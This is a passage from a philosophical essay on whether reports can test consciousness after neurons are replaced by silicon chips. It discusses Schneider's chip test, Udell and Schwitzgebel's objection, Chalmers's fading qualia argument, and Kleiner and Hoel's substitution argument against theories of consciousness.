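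Even if genuine introspection is never wrong, we couldn't tell from a subject's report whether she had lost experience. She would say the same thing whether she was making a genuine judgment or only what Macpherson calls a pseudo-judgment.

Making the replacement gradual does not help either. Schneider wants small steps so that the subject can notice a loss early, but Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that a gradual change can be easier to miss. People with glaucoma can lose much of their sight over a decade and still think their vision is normal.

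Another difficulty is that if a subject complained, engineers would adjust the chip and try again until she stopped. This process would select for chips that produce reassuring reports. Schneider thinks it unlikely that anyone could deliberately build a chip that falsely signalled consciousness, but engineers might build one by accident in this way.

They could reduce this risk by adjusting the chips only until the subject regained her abilities, such as sorting colours, and asking about her experience afterwards. Suppose that chip after chip restored normal sorting, but subjects kept saying that they just knew which colour was which and no longer saw any. They would resemble Block's super-blindsighter. Their reports would be some evidence that the chips had removed colour experience. A subject's assurance that all was well would be weaker evidence that the experience remained. But subjects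 would say something new only if the chips' signals differed from those of the old neurons. The missing signals might then have caused the loss, and better silicon chips might restore the experience.

Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test, which is that replacing a brain one part at a time could help to check that the chips had preserved the right internal structure. A supporter of integrated information theory, for example, might worry that a silicon copy of a brain behaved normally but lacked the brain's feedback. For wholly artificial systems, they conclude that unless people with different theories of consciousness can accept the same test, we would have to rely on particular theories and might never agree.

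### Does the objection defeat Chalmers's argument?

*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* turns the same point against Chalmers. His argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot is conscious, and who therefore don't believe Robot when it says that it sees bright red. They should be just as suspicious of a subject with a single neuron left, who says the same thing for almost the same reasons. They do believe the original person, at the other end of the series, and Joe is somewhere in between. Schwitzgebel argues that one could extend trust from the original person towards Joe, or distrust from Robot towards Joe, and that the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

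He adds that Joe's mistake would be easy to explain. If you looked at a red tree through a device that turned red light green, you would judge that the tree was green, and nobody would be surprised that you were wrong despite your excellent eyesight. The chips would mislead Joe in the same way, by sending the rest of his brain its usual signals.

The best reply is that the fading qualia argument, unlike the chip test, doesn't use the subject's answers as evidence. Chalmers supposes that Joe's answers are false and says that such a mistake would be very implausible. He can also distinguish Joe from Robot, because his rule about accurate introspection covers only conscious beings. Joe's false claims would be exceptions to the rule, but an unconscious Robot's would not.

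This reply seems right within its limits. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection is a serious problem for the chip test, because the test depends on answers that its intended audience has reason to distrust. The objection doesn't by itself refute Chalmers's argument, but it strengthens Block's doubt about applying the rule to a half-silicon brain, because it explains how the chips could mislead the subject.

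Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant to treat the original person, Joe and Robot as all being conscious and right about their experience. This modestly supports Chalmers, but it may not persuade the doubters, who suspect that nature is inelegant in this respect.

Schwitzgebel also applies the objection to the switch between two circuits. People often miss small changes of colour. A shade of maroon might look slightly different after a blink without your noticing, because your memory for colours isn't that precise. A change from red to blue is much larger, but a person could miss it for a similar reason if they had no memory or concept that could register the difference. He also points out that adding a spare circuit and a switch changes the brain's functional organisation, which might matter if experience depends on the whole system.

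### Same report, different system

The chip test shows how hard it is to check one person's report. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that nearly every theory of consciousness faces a similar difficulty.

They describe a test of a theory as a comparison between a prediction and an inference. The experimenter uses the theory to predict one or more possible experiences from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, and infers an experience from other data, usually a report. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, which is written inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*), where *o* is all the data from one trial.

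The substitution argument involves changing the system that produces a person's report, keeping the report the same, and checking whether a theory's prediction about the person's experience changes. For example, on one simple theory, people experience colour only if the colour area of the brain contains feedback loops. A woman looks at an apple and says that she sees red. A surgeon then replaces her colour area with a chip that sends the same signals to the rest of her brain but has no loops.

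| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Her report** | "I see red" | "I see red" |
| **What the experimenter infers** | Red | Red |
| **What the scan shows** | Feedback loops | No feedback loops |
| **What the theory predicts** | Red | No colour |
| **Do they match?** | Yes | No |

A system can often do without loops if it has more parts. Suppose a unit counts flashes of light by feeding its total back to itself and adding one at each flash. You could instead give each flash its own unit, and have each unit add one to the total it receives and pass the result to the next. After three flashes both arrangements give three, but in the second, no unit's output returns to it. Doerig and colleagues used this kind of unfolding in 2019 to argue against integrated information theory.

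After the operation, either the theory is wrong or the woman's report is false. Kleiner and Hoel prove a general version of this result. They assume that a system's internal data can vary while its report stays the same, and that for any set of data there is another for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. It follows that every possible report can come from some system for which the theory contradicts the report. So either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

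A theory can escape this by making its predictions depend entirely on the reports, for example by holding that people experience exactly what they report. No operation could then change the prediction without changing the report, but no experiment could count against the theory either. It would imply that a patient with Anton syndrome who reports seeing a white coat experiences one, and nobody would need to examine him to confirm it. Kleiner and Hoel describe the resulting dilemma: if predictions and reports can vary independently, the theory is already falsified, provided that at least some reports are reliable; if the predictions depend strictly on the reports, the theory is either already falsified or impossible to test.

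They think the second problem arguably affects global workspace theory, but that depends on how researchers identify what is in the workspace. If researchers go by what a person can report, the theory can't conflict with the reports. If they go by the sudden spread of brain activity that Dehaene describes, the theory can conflict with the reports, and it faces the first problem instead.

Researchers disagree about whether functionalist theories can avoid this problem. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that substitutions do not exist for a broad class of these theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replies by substituting the shortest program that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches what we would infer from the outputs, which are the same. If the prediction never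 changes, it does not depend on how the original system worked, and the theory is trivial.

Chalmers's own replacement is less of a threat to functionalism because it preserves the organisation of the brain as well as the reports. A theory based on that organisation therefore predicts the same experience before and after. A theory on which experience requires neurons predicts a change in experience, which conflicts with what Robot says, but its supporters already think that Robot's reports are false.

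The weak point in Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument is the assumption that the same report justifies the same inference whatever system it comes from. Someone who trusts reports from people with ordinary brains, but not from people with chips in their brains, can reject that assumption and accept the theory's prediction over the woman's second report.

Kleiner and Hoel consider a restriction of this kind, under which only human reports count. They object that we could then learn nothing about other animals' experience from their behaviour, even if a complex animal acted as if it were in pain while a theory predicted that it felt none. They add that researchers could probably change the internal data without changing the report even in an ordinary human brain, for instance with magnetic stimulation. The second objection is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to trust an unfamiliar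 kind of system, but it is a prediction about experiments, and their proof doesn't establish it.

### Could another measure settle it?

Kleiner and Hoel say that scientists in other fields avoid this problem because they can measure each of the two things they compare independently of the other. To test a theory of how temperature depends on the movement of molecules, a physicist can measure that movement and also use a thermometer. But in consciousness research, the state of the brain determines both the scan and the report.

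But the movement of molecules also determines what a thermometer shows. Thermometers are trustworthy because people spent a long time checking them against other measures. Schwitzgebel, drawing on the historian Hasok Chang, describes how this happened. People began with what felt hot or cold and noticed that fluids expanded as things felt hotter. They could then use the fluids to correct their sensations, for example when a lukewarm object felt cold to a hand that had just been in warm water. By comparing many imperfect measures, they gradually arrived at accurate thermometers and a good theory of temperature.

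Some researchers hope to study consciousness in the same way. One possible measure is widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Another is the ability to learn a link between two stimuli separated by a gap in time, which some evidence suggests requires consciousness of the stimuli. If several measures agreed with one another and with most reports, researchers could use them to correct the reports that didn't fit. Schwitzgebel thinks this could eventually work, but regards a theory that applies to every kind of system as a distant hope.

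These measures would be especially hard to use on a perfect replacement. Both depend on what the brain's parts do, so they would give the same result before and after the operation even if all experience had disappeared. A chemical test for living neurons would give a different result, but it would do so even if experience hadn't changed. To choose between these two kinds of test, researchers would already need to know whether experience depends on what the parts do or on what they are made of.
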